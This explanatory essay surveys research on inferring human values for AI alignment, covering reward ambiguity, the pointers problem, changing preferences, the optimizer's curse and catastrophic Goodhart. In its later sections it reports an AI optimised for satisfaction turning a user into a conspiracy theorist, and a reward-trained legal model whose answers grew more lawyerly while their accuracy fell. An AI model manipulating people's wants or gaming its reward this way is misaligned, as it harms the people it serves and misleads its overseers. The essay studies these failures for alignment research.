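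A critic objected that this shows only that a sensible explanation would be complicated. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the sensible explanation might still be the shortest way to produce it. The critic added that the same reasoning would undermine physics. One could "explain" the universe with a starting state that lists everything that ever happens and laws that do nothing, yet physicists still find real laws. Armstrong granted that the first half of the argument has much stronger formal support than the second. He said two bits of extra information would exclude the three bad explanations, but others almost as bad would replace them, and anyone who kept excluding them would eventually have specified the right answer themselves.

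The critic is right that the second half is unproved, but the minus signs remain a problem. If a physicist put two minus signs that cancel out into a theory, its forecasts would stay the same, so either version would do. But a helper acts on the reward function without the planner, so a minus sign there changes which fruit Fred gets.

### Wants and beliefs in economics

Economists have a related problem even when they assume that people are rational. In a field called dynamic discrete choice, they use people's choices over time to infer how much people value each outcome, what they believe each action will lead to, and how much weight they give to the future. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone don't determine all three.

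Suppose a household below the dam turns down flood insurance that costs $100 a year, and that it would pay up to its expected loss (the numbers are invented). It may put the chance of a flood at 0.5% a year and mind a flood as much as losing $10,000, an expected loss of $50. Or it may put the chance at 2% but mind a flood only as much as losing $4,000, an expected loss of $80. Either way, it refuses. Now suppose engineers convince everyone that the true chance is 2%. In the first case the expected loss rises to $200 and the household buys the insurance, but in the second it still refuses. The two explanations fit the original choice equally well, but they lead to different predictions when circumstances change, and to different views about how much the household would suffer in a flood.

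There are more unknowns than data. If a person faces ten kinds of situation with two options in each, a complete record of their behaviour consists of ten probabilities. Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers behind that behaviour, which describe the person's values, their beliefs and how much weight they give the future.

Economists fill the gap with assumptions, often that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and that the value of one option in each situation is known, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. Rawat and Rust call the assumption about the known option "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly but still have the wrong values and make wrong predictions in new conditions. An economist can even get a perfect fit without learning anything. If Fred takes the apple 80% of the time, the economist can set the apple's value to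 the logarithm of 0.8 and the pear's to the logarithm of 0.2. The standard formula for choice then returns 80% and 20%.

Better evidence can replace some of the assumptions. If economists observe the same person in two environments that work in sufficiently different ways, they can recover the person's values up to a constant. If they already know the values, they can work out the beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so their choice of where to serve reveals how they think each direction affects their chances. But these methods assume that people choose well given their beliefs, apart from some random variation. Without that assumption, all three explanations of Fred's apple remain possible, even if economists watch him in more environments.

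### What behaviour reveals about new situations

A real machine will have only records of what people have done, not the complete table, and it will need to know what they would choose in circumstances that have never existed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about its choices in a new environment. They study AI agents, but their mathematics applies to any agent that models how the world works and picks the action it expects to turn out best. People fit this description only partly, so their behaviour is probably harder to bound.

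In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works. Then doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models, either of which the AI might have learned. Their recovery rates are:

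| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models match on everything anyone has observed, but they lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. Someone who has only watched the AI can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The observer can still infer that, whatever model the AI has learned, it must expect treatment 1 to do at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0 and at most 80 points better. Without any data, the range would be −100 to +100. Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the new condition was already common among the old cases, or if the observer has seen the agent in several environments. Sometimes it narrows enough to prove that the agent won't take a particular action. But if the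 observer knows that something will change but not how, they can't use past behaviour to rule anything out.

These results assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that this notion agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy by the official measure, the lower limit falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the range is again −100 to +100. Similarly, a machine's records of people could help it predict how a town will react to a dam much like those in neighbouring towns, but they would be little help in predicting the town's reaction to something unprecedented unless the machine already had a good idea of what the townspeople want.

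### Wanting things that may not exist

Even someone who reasoned perfectly could have wants that their behaviour doesn't reveal. The alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about the real world, and they think about it using their own concepts. Fred wants the diamond itself, not just the belief that he has it. But what he means by "diamond" depends on his picture of the world, which may be incomplete or wrong.

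Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The person doesn't notice it and ranks that world highly. In other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that people want genocides kept out of the news.

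People choose based on what they believe about the world, so their choices can't show how they would value things their beliefs leave out. Their choices also reveal nothing about wants they can't act on. Someone may sincerely care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or influence, or hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily. A machine with the complete table could look up what this person would say about the strangers and the friend, but it would have to assume that they mean it.

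Other wants are about things that don't exist. Suppose some townspeople oppose the dam because the reservoir would cover a graveyard and disturb their ancestors' spirits. A superintelligence that used the townspeople's picture of the world would make worse predictions about everything from floods to medicine. But if it used its own picture, which presumably has no spirits in it, nothing in that picture would correspond to what the townspeople want to protect. This is an example of what Wentworth calls the pointers problem, the general task of matching the concepts in one mind to things in the world. At the time, he considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

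Many concepts seem to match up easily between different minds. Trees grow all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others, so even an alien would have reason to notice the pattern. A commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested that a machine with a good command of English would know what people's words refer to, but another replied that it might still mean something different by them. A person's concept of a fusion power generator may include that it is safe to stand next to, while a machine's may include only what matters for producing energy efficiently.

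In the case of the spirits, the most promising suggestion is that the machine should learn how people respond when they discover that something they cared about isn't real. This has happened often, and people have usually kept part of the concern. A townsperson who stopped believing in spirits might still want the graves treated with respect, which the builders could do by moving them. The machine would again have to extrapolate, by predicting how someone would revise their concepts, and different people may revise them differently.

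### How people manage

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree, even though Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these did not come from observing behaviour. On this view the problem can be solved, but only if someone supplies the assumptions.

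Fairly modest assumptions may help a machine a lot in inferring what people want. If it assumes that people usually get what they want in simple choices, it can dismiss the anti-rational explanation of Fred's apple. It might also assume that easy choices reveal more than hard ones. Suppose someone will lose a foot unless they can say whether the billionth digit of pi is even, and they guess wrong. Nobody would conclude that they wanted to lose the foot, since they would keep it if offered a direct choice. A machine that allows for people's limited ability to calculate wouldn't conclude that either. Christiano agreed that a machine should model people as having such limits, but said the question was how. The casino example shows why this is hard. Walking in is an easy choice, and Fred makes it every Friday, but people would still disagree about whether he wants to gamble.

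Machines may also pick up these assumptions from human writing, which is full of people explaining what others wanted and where they went wrong. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, used to worry that a robot asked to tidy a room would sweep away a house of cards. By the time of the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Dragan could ask the company's Gemini model and be told that the person would probably care about it. Relying on such answers still involves the normative assumption that what people write about each other's wants is mostly right. That assumption seems reasonable for a house of cards, but less so where cultures disagree.

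Brain data might reveal desires that a person never acts on or mentions. It could also show how the person makes decisions, which would help to exclude planners that work in some other way. For example, no one expects to find that Fred's brain identifies the best fruit and then picks the worst. But in an exchange with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes guessed that even with a perfect model of the brain, he would need a further rule for inferring preferences, beliefs and biases from it. A brain scan might show that a gambler has a strong craving and a weaker wish to stop, but we would need another assumption to decide which of them is what the gambler wants and which is an error.

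One response to Christiano's problem is that avoiding catastrophe takes far less knowledge than running a city well. An AI with a simple description of a few human limitations might recognise nearly all the actions people would regard as disastrous, even if it couldn't tell whether someone would prefer a new city to be more like New York or Jakarta.

### Inferring wants from other wants

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives a reason to expect that people's wants about catastrophes are easy to infer. People never get to show their attitude to most of the things they care about. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to run away from one. He is still highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight either.

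He can infer this because people want many things for the sake of other things. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and scorpions sting. De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should make the same kind of inference, from wants to other wants as well as from actions to wants. In its simplest form, his formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of some further outcome x, according to the person's beliefs, and the sum covers all such outcomes.

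His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 15 to 5, an impact of +10. If she rates the injection itself at −2, the vaccine is worth 8 to her. A system that only recorded her choice might conclude she likes being vaccinated. A system that represents her reasons can also predict that she would skip the vaccine if she were already immune, and that she would welcome other ways of avoiding flu.

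The same method applies to events that have never happened. Nobody in the town has lived through a dam burst, but one would threaten their lives, homes, children and nearly everything else they value. A machine could be wrong about several of these wants and still conclude that the townspeople don't want the dam to burst. De Font-Reaulx infers that a machine that can reason this way should easily work out a normal human attitude to large catastrophes.

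He also rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, and this is harder to accept. His method explains some wants by means of others, but it has to start from things people want for their own sake, which may be numerous and hard to weigh against each other. It also makes the normative assumption that people's wants fit together sensibly. And the structure of people's reasons does not supply the exact numbers needed to settle a close decision like the one about the valley.

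The method also uses the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. A machine using the formula could infer both that he wants to smoke and that he would not want to if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should help him smoke.

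## What if people's wants change, or the AI changes them?

The smoker would change his mind if he learned one fact about his health. But people's wants also change when they haven't been wrong about anything. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of this from psychology and economics. Teenagers care more than other people about novelty and the approval of friends, while older people care more about close relationships. After a difficult choice, people often like what they picked more than they did before choosing, especially if they were unsure at first.

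Even a machine that predicted all these changes perfectly would have to decide whether to act on the person's evaluation now, later, or looking back. Better prediction also wouldn't solve the problems that arise if a person could reach different conclusions on reflection, or if the machine's own actions changed the evaluation it was trying to predict.

### Aneri's two careers

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who has two job offers, one from the police and one from her local council as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than deciding things for herself. The council job would leave her some room to do both, but police work would leave very little room for her own decisions, so with her present values she would find it frustrating. But people's values tend to shift towards those that suit their work. After some years in the police,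 Aneri would value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

Some invented scores out of 10 show the difficulty:

| | Conservation | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri's values now | 7 | 3 |
| Her values after years in the police | 4 | 8 |

She will be glad of her choice whichever job she takes, but only the council job leaves her present values unchanged. A perfect predictor could fill in every number in the table and still not know which job to recommend. Her present values favour the conservation job, but if what matters is how well each life suits the person who ends up living it, the police job scores higher, by 8 to 7.

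Pettigrew, a philosopher who spent more than ten years deciding whether to adopt a child, thinks Aneri should treat herself as a group of selves and average their scores. Suppose her present self has a weight of w and her later self has the rest. Conservation scores 7 whatever w is, because both selves have the same values if she takes that job. The police score

3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

which is more than 7 only if w is below 0.2. So the recommendation depends on how much say her present self gets. Pettigrew spends the second half of the book on how to set such weights, and they are not something a machine could discover by predicting Aneri more accurately.

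How people will feel after a change may not be a good guide to what they want if the change also alters their values. The philosopher L. A. Paul explores this problem in *The Transformative Experience* with a story about vampires who drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing that ever happened to them. In a short piece for Oxford University Press, Paul explains that you cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and that becoming one changes your core preferences. A superintelligence might help with your ignorance, at least by predicting how satisfied you would be. But your friends have already told you how satisfied they are, and you might still wonder whether their enthusiasm should count, since it comes from values they acquired by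 becoming vampires.

Another of Pettigrew's cases shows more clearly that later approval can be a bad guide. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but if she waits three months, the risk is gone. If she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, because she will love her child and would not exchange it for any other. Few people would accept this as a reason to conceive now, even though the prediction that she will be glad is correct. Pettigrew reports a similar worry from Cass Sunstein and Paul about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. If a nudge leads people into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed them.

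Relying only on present values also causes problems. Fernando, another example from Pettigrew's book, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money. If only his present values count, he should sign and ignore what he will want later. The same problem arises for whole societies, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system closely aligned to people's past preferences will drift further out of alignment as values change.

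*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests looking at why people's preferences changed. If someone's answers to moral questions change because they have formed a settled view, the later answers should probably count. If they change because the person has stopped considering all the information, the earlier answers may be better. This would help with many ordinary changes of mind, but not with Aneri's, because neither of her selves is careless.

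### Reflection that ends in different places

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and Christiano's designs rely on what people would conclude after long reflection. Such reflection could settle a disagreement between Aneri's selves if both would reach the same conclusion. Carlsmith doubts that it would reliably do this, for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone can predict it.

He compares people with a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in one place in its code. The programmers could make this robot far more intelligent and then check that its goal was still the same. People's wants, beliefs and habits are tangled together, and reflection is supposed to turn them into a consistent set of values. Nobody can check whether reflection preserved the person's values, because the person had no consistent set beforehand to compare the result with.

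Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Fred is an altruist, and it would convert him too. Today he would call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say it had opened his eyes. Suppose there is also a book about famine relief that protects people against the novel if they read it first, but has no effect on them if they read it second. If Fred reads both, he ends up an altruist or an egoist depending on which he reads first.

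Fred could read ten books in 3,628,800 different orders. A superintelligence might work through all of them and correctly report that he ends up an altruist in 60% and an egoist in 40%. It would then need a rule for choosing between the two. It could go with the majority, or with the order Fred would have picked himself, but no fact about Fred's reading shows which rule is right. The superintelligence can predict exactly what Fred would conclude in every case, so the difficulty doesn't come from chaos in the brain.

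Carlsmith considers several rules for how Fred should reflect. One is to give Fred all the facts, but facts alone don't determine what he should want for its own sake, and "all the facts" would presumably include the novel. Another is to use Fred's present attitudes to decide how he should reflect, but he may be torn or mistaken about that too, and some people would happily choose a way of reflecting that locked in their present mistakes. Asking how an ideal Fred would want to reflect is circular, since we don't yet know which Fred is ideal. Nor is it enough that Fred would approve of the process afterward, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

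More checking doesn't obviously help. If ten copies of Fred review each step of his reasoning for a thousand years, we can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who reviewed the reviewers. Carlsmith thinks people can treat their imagined wiser selves as advisers, but have to decide for themselves which advice to follow.

He allows that these selves may agree on a lot. For example, hardly any version of Fred would want to spend his life torturing cats. Defenders of CEV build on this kind of agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that where humanity's course is unpredictable, the system should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". He also thought different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. A CEV system could look for one that clearly stood out, and if there were several good ones, he did not much mind which it chose.

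Arbital adds that if people's extrapolated wants agreed on nothing, the designers should suspect their method of extrapolation. It also doesn't count every change as progress, so the system should not simply predict what people will think in a thousand years. By then they might have accidentally made themselves blissfully content while trying to modify their own brains. CEV's focus on better knowledge, argument and self-understanding would exclude that accident, but it could still allow Fred's novel, which might persuade him by argument.

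Acting only on agreement works well for avoiding catastrophes and for choices that can wait, but less well for the dam. If the town needs electricity this decade, leaving the valley alone for another generation is also a decision, and it will affect what that generation comes to want. The amount of agreement also depends on whose conclusions the system includes. If all the possible Freds have to agree, one Fred with very unusual views can block everything, but leaving him out requires another rule.

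### Two correct predictions about one reservoir

Suppose a system will build the dam if it predicts that most of the town's next generation will prefer a reservoir to the valley. If it builds the dam, children will grow up sailing on the reservoir, and 80% of them will prefer it. If it doesn't, they will grow up walking in the valley, and only 20% will prefer a reservoir.

Let p be the share that the system predicts will prefer the reservoir, and f(p) the share that actually does once the system has acted on its prediction:

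f(p) = 80% if p is above 50%, and 20% otherwise

A prediction p is correct if f(p) = p, which mathematicians call a fixed point. This case has two fixed points. If the system predicts 80%, it builds the dam and 80% prefer the reservoir. If it predicts 20%, it leaves the valley alone and 20% prefer the reservoir. Only these two predictions are correct, and they are equally accurate, so the system can't use accuracy to choose between them.

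Sometimes a person would regret either choice. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, so she will think the book is poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had. A system therefore can't work out what to advise her by predicting which choice she will be glad of.

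The system can make a separate forecast for each action instead of predicting a single number. It might forecast 80% if it builds the dam and 20% if it doesn't. Both forecasts can be right, so there is no paradox. But the system then faces the same choice as Aneri, between two futures in which people prefer the future they live in.

Yudkowsky noticed a circularity in his own proposal, CEV. CEV would predict whether people today are threatening something that people in the future will value. But CEV would also be one of the main forces shaping that future, so its predictions would depend on its own actions. In 2004 he wrote that he was still thinking about how to keep this "order-of-evaluation problem" from becoming an infinite recursion.

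### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It replaces the usual single reward function with one for each state of mind the person could be in, and lets the AI's actions change that state of mind as well as the world. Two reward functions can then score the same action differently, and the designers have to decide which score counts.

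In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently wants the AI never to show him these theories, even if he later becomes a believer. As a believer, he would want the AI always to show them, even if he later stopped believing, so no policy is best by both standards.

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment, roughly as recommendation systems do when they maximise clicks. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he hates it. By the second he believes them, so each one scores +100. After three, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and converting Bob is the best plan. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states of mind and an irreversible change. If the changed person can be kept even slightly more satisfied on average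 than the original, an AI that plans far enough ahead will do best by making the change.

Making an AI plan less far ahead does not reliably fix the problem. An AI that optimizes only for the next click may recommend misleading headlines because it doesn't account for the trust it will lose later. An AI that plans further ahead can predict that loss and avoid such headlines.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts:

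| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI makes people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any change is fine if the final person approves |
| The person at the start | People get stuck with their old wants, or become miserable fulfilling them |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
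| The person at each moment, but the AI must not change them | There may be almost nothing the AI can do |
| The person at each moment, with the AI looking one step ahead | The AI is less useful and may still manipulate |
| One chosen version of the person, as in CEV | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Hibbard's design falls roughly in the third row, because its judges are models of people as they are today. This avoids the circularity in the reservoir example, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his wants, the AI will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues point out that relearning his values at intervals, as Hibbard planned, may not help, because Bob will say he wants more conspiracy theories when the AI asks him again.

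Helping someone get what they originally wanted can also change what they want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one, but he hates the life. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

The last row formalizes the idea of acting only where the endpoints agree. The AI may do something only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to any other would make things better for one version only by making them worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues say that if an AI has no acceptable actions, people might ask whether to build it at all. In the reservoir example,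 though, doing nothing produces a generation that loves the valley, so it isn't neutral.

These examples are deliberately simple, and none uses data from real people. They also cover only states of mind that the AI could bring about, which probably excludes most of the idealised people in CEV. The mathematics assumes that the AI already knows every reward function and exactly how its actions would change them, but Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. They also note that a different story with the same numbers can change people's opinion of the influence. For example, many people would approve if Bob's AI had given him piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved.

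They are still cautiously optimistic, because humans manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wants count. This is a reason for optimism about everyday help, but people rarely have as much power over each other's wants as a superintelligence might have.

### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that requiring every possible self to agree is too restrictive, because any system that people use will influence what they want. Even asking a question can do this. People like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers mean the same thing. So a yearly survey could affect how the townspeople feel about the dam.

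Under one proposal, an AI would try to improve a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change the person. One limit is that the AI should avoid worsening conflicts between the person's wants. For example, someone may work long hours to support their family until the work damages the family. Another limit concerns how much the person would regret the whole course of events at the end. The AI would also have to avoid manipulating people or distorting their beliefs.

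It makes sense to combine several limits, because each can catch cases that another misses. The limit on regret would allow people to become vampires, because vampires regret nothing, so a limit on influence would have to prevent it. But somebody has to decide how much influence is too much, and a limit strict enough to rule out becoming a vampire might also rule out going to school. Kanwal and Tran present their mathematics as a sketch and don't specify how strict the limits should be.

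### Would a correct prediction be enough?

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers usually treat the world as if it will not react to their systems, an approach it calls solipsistic. But people, institutions and other AIs adapt to a powerful system once it is in use. A forecast can change events, as when a predicted election result affects who votes. Past data cannot show how a society will respond to a system unlike any it has seen, and the number of possible combinations of responses is enormous. There may also be several stable arrangements a society could settle into, some much better than others, and introducing the system can influence which one it reaches.

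A superintelligence might overcome some of these difficulties, since it could include people's reactions in its forecasts. Trivedi and colleagues therefore also argue that even if an AI could foresee every response, it could not legitimately impose the result. Open societies require that people affected by an important decision can challenge it, demand reasons and contribute what they know. They also deliberately leave some disagreements about values unresolved, and an AI that optimises one objective would settle them.

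Suppose a system correctly predicts that 70% of the townspeople would vote for the dam, and starts building it without holding the vote. The 30% who would have voted against it never had a chance to argue their case, and the majority never agreed to it. Nothing has been lost if the only purpose of voting is to find out what people want, but many people would think the town had been wronged, even if they liked the dam.

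A defender of CEV could answer that a good predictor would foresee this objection and hold the vote, just as CEV would shut itself down if people wanted that. But this answer treats taking part in the decision as one more thing people want, which the system could weigh against cheaper electricity. Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a limit on what any system may do, however well ignoring that limit would serve people's other wants. Their argument rests on political theory and probably won't convince someone who thinks only outcomes matter.

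A real vote on the dam would cost little compared with building it, and would give the townspeople a chance to change each other's minds before anyone floods the valley. But most of the people who will live beside the dam have not been born yet and cannot vote. Whoever speaks for them has to predict what they will want, even though the decision will help shape those wants.

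## What happens when a system optimises a slightly wrong prediction?

Suppose the townspeople's wants never changed, and a system could predict with only small errors how they would judge any plan for the valley. It could still choose badly. Its record of accuracy comes from typical plans, but it will act on the plan with the highest predicted score out of a huge number. That plan usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the system overestimates it.

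People who study auctions call this the winner's curse. If twenty companies bid for an oil field and each honestly estimates its worth, the winner is probably one that guessed too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average from an option worth zero.

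### A thousand plans

Now suppose a system compares 1,000 plans that really differ in value. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system's prediction for each plan is the true value plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution.

The best of 1,000 such plans is worth about 3.2 on average. Each prediction is a plan's true value plus an error, and the two vary equally, so predictions spread out √2 times as widely as true values. The highest prediction therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. On average, half of that is true value and half is error, so the system picks a plan worth about 2.3 when one worth about 3.2 was available.

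If the errors have a standard deviation of s, then

prediction for the chosen plan = 3.24 × √(1 + s²)

true value of the chosen plan = 3.24 / √(1 + s²)

| Size of errors (s) | Predicted value | True value | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 89% |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 71% |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 45% |
| 5 | 16.53 | 0.64 | 20% |

The last column is also the correlation between predictions and true values. GPT-4's simulated effects correlated with real experimental effects at 0.85, so a planner that predicted this well would keep 85% of the gain, provided its errors were as well behaved as those in the table.

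More search still helps here. With a million plans and s = 1, the chosen plan is worth 3.4 on average, although the system predicts 6.9. Overoptimisation is worse, because it means pursuing an imperfect measure so hard that the true aim is served less well. Whether it happens depends on how the errors relate to the scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every option by the same amount does no harm, because the options are still ranked correctly.

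A system that knows how large its errors are can correct its predictions. With s = 1, it should halve each one, which turns 4.6 into an accurate 2.3. Halving every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system still picks the same plan. But the correction helps when one of the alternatives is well understood. If the system knows that leaving the valley alone is worth exactly 3, halving the 4.6 will lead it to do that instead of building something worth 2.3.

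### Rare, large errors

Suppose instead that 999 of the 1,000 predictions are exactly right, and the prediction for one randomly chosen plan is too high by 10. The average error is only 0.01. But the system will almost always choose the overrated plan, which is worth 0 on average, so a single mistake removes the whole gain.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this happens in general. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, the true values are much less so, and the two are independent. As a system requires higher and higher predicted scores, the average true value of the options that qualify falls back to that of an option picked at random, because almost every extremely high score is due to an extreme error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails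 and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to score an AI's answers. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that its errors have light tails. This is mildly reassuring about current systems, but the favourable theorem requires errors to be independent of true value, and real errors probably aren't. Later reward models may also have heavier tails.

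Falling back to a random option would probably be harmful, because a random possible future is probably unlike the present. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an AI's results with two reference points. The first is what happens if nobody deploys the AI. The second is a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is usually far worse because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the first, while a catastrophe takes the world much of the way down to the second, undoing what earlier generations built.

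### Predicting people's mistakes

So far "error" has covered two problems. The system may mispredict the townspeople, for example by expecting them to like a concrete promenade that they would hate. Or it may perfectly predict their judgement when that judgement is wrong. Suppose they would tour the finished reservoir, see clear water and approve, without noticing that mercury was building up in the fish. A perfect prediction of their approval would then give the plan a high score.

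The calculation with 1,000 plans shows how much each problem matters. Suppose the townspeople's judgement of a plan equals its true value plus their own mistake, and the system's prediction equals their judgement plus its own error. If the mistakes and the errors each vary as much as the true values, the chosen plan is worth 3.24 / √3, or about 1.9. If the system predicts the townspeople perfectly, this rises to 2.3. The remaining gap to 3.2 comes from the townspeople's mistakes, so a better model of their judgement won't close it.

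Better prediction could make the result worse. If one plan in the thousand would fool everybody, a crude model of the townspeople might give it an ordinary score, while a perfect model would rank it first. *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) describes this danger for an AI that learns from examples people have labelled as good. The explanation that best fits the labels is "the things the humans would give as examples", which includes their mistakes. Steiner expected the problem to appear only once an AI was very capable and working outside its training conditions.

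The AI could instead treat the examples as people's attempts to point at something. Someone who shows it real strawberries and leaves out plastic ones means the fruit, even if a good plastic strawberry would fool them. To learn this, the AI has to distinguish what people mean from what they would accept, which again requires a model of their errors.

The two problems also need different checks. Asking the townspeople will reveal that they hate the promenade. But they would give the same mistaken approval if asked about the reservoir, so somebody has to test the fish to find that problem.

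Training a language model to maximise an automated score can make its answers look better while making them less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model this way on legal questions. On 320 test questions, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, as it went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

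### Can a strict enough test rule out disaster?

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it reshape the world with increasing power. The agent's values count as catastrophic if the result approaches the worst possible outcome by human standards as the agent's power grows.

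In the simplest version, the world has a fixed number of possible states, and the test limits how many of them the agent may rate differently from people. The example is an AI that sets two switches at a railway junction, where both trains will crash if both turn:

| What the trains do | Human rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
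| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three states out of four but will still crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, some catastrophic agent can pass any test that allows even one disagreement. Twenty switches can be set in more than a million ways, so an agent could match human ratings on 99.9999% of them and still aim for a crash. The test can allow more disagreements if people rate many states as perfect, because a catastrophic agent would then have to disagree about all of those too.

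Their strongest result concerns a world that varies continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. The test now allows a set of values to differ slightly from human values anywhere, and by a lot in a small share of cases. However strict these limits are, some catastrophic set of values passes. The proof starts with human values and adds a spike that gives the worst state the top rating. The spike can always be made narrow enough to stay within the limits.

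In the last version, the agent cares about everything people care about, but in different proportions. A restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer unhappy. How bad the result is depends on which combinations of meals and satisfaction are possible. The agent will at least avoid any outcome it could improve in one respect without worsening another.

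These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass such tests, but not how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the values in their main proof are not particularly natural. An AI that has learned to give thousands of crashes low ratings is unlikely to give one crash a perfect rating. The theorems also assume that the agent's power grows without limit. Still, a powerful search will find a spike even if spikes are very rare, so good results on a random sample of states are weak evidence of safety.

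In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy estimate how much information people would have to supply to make a goal safe for a very capable agent. Their estimate is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes people would have to list in case the agent can't reach most of them. They suggest this could be millions or billions of terabytes for an AI that maintains a company's software.

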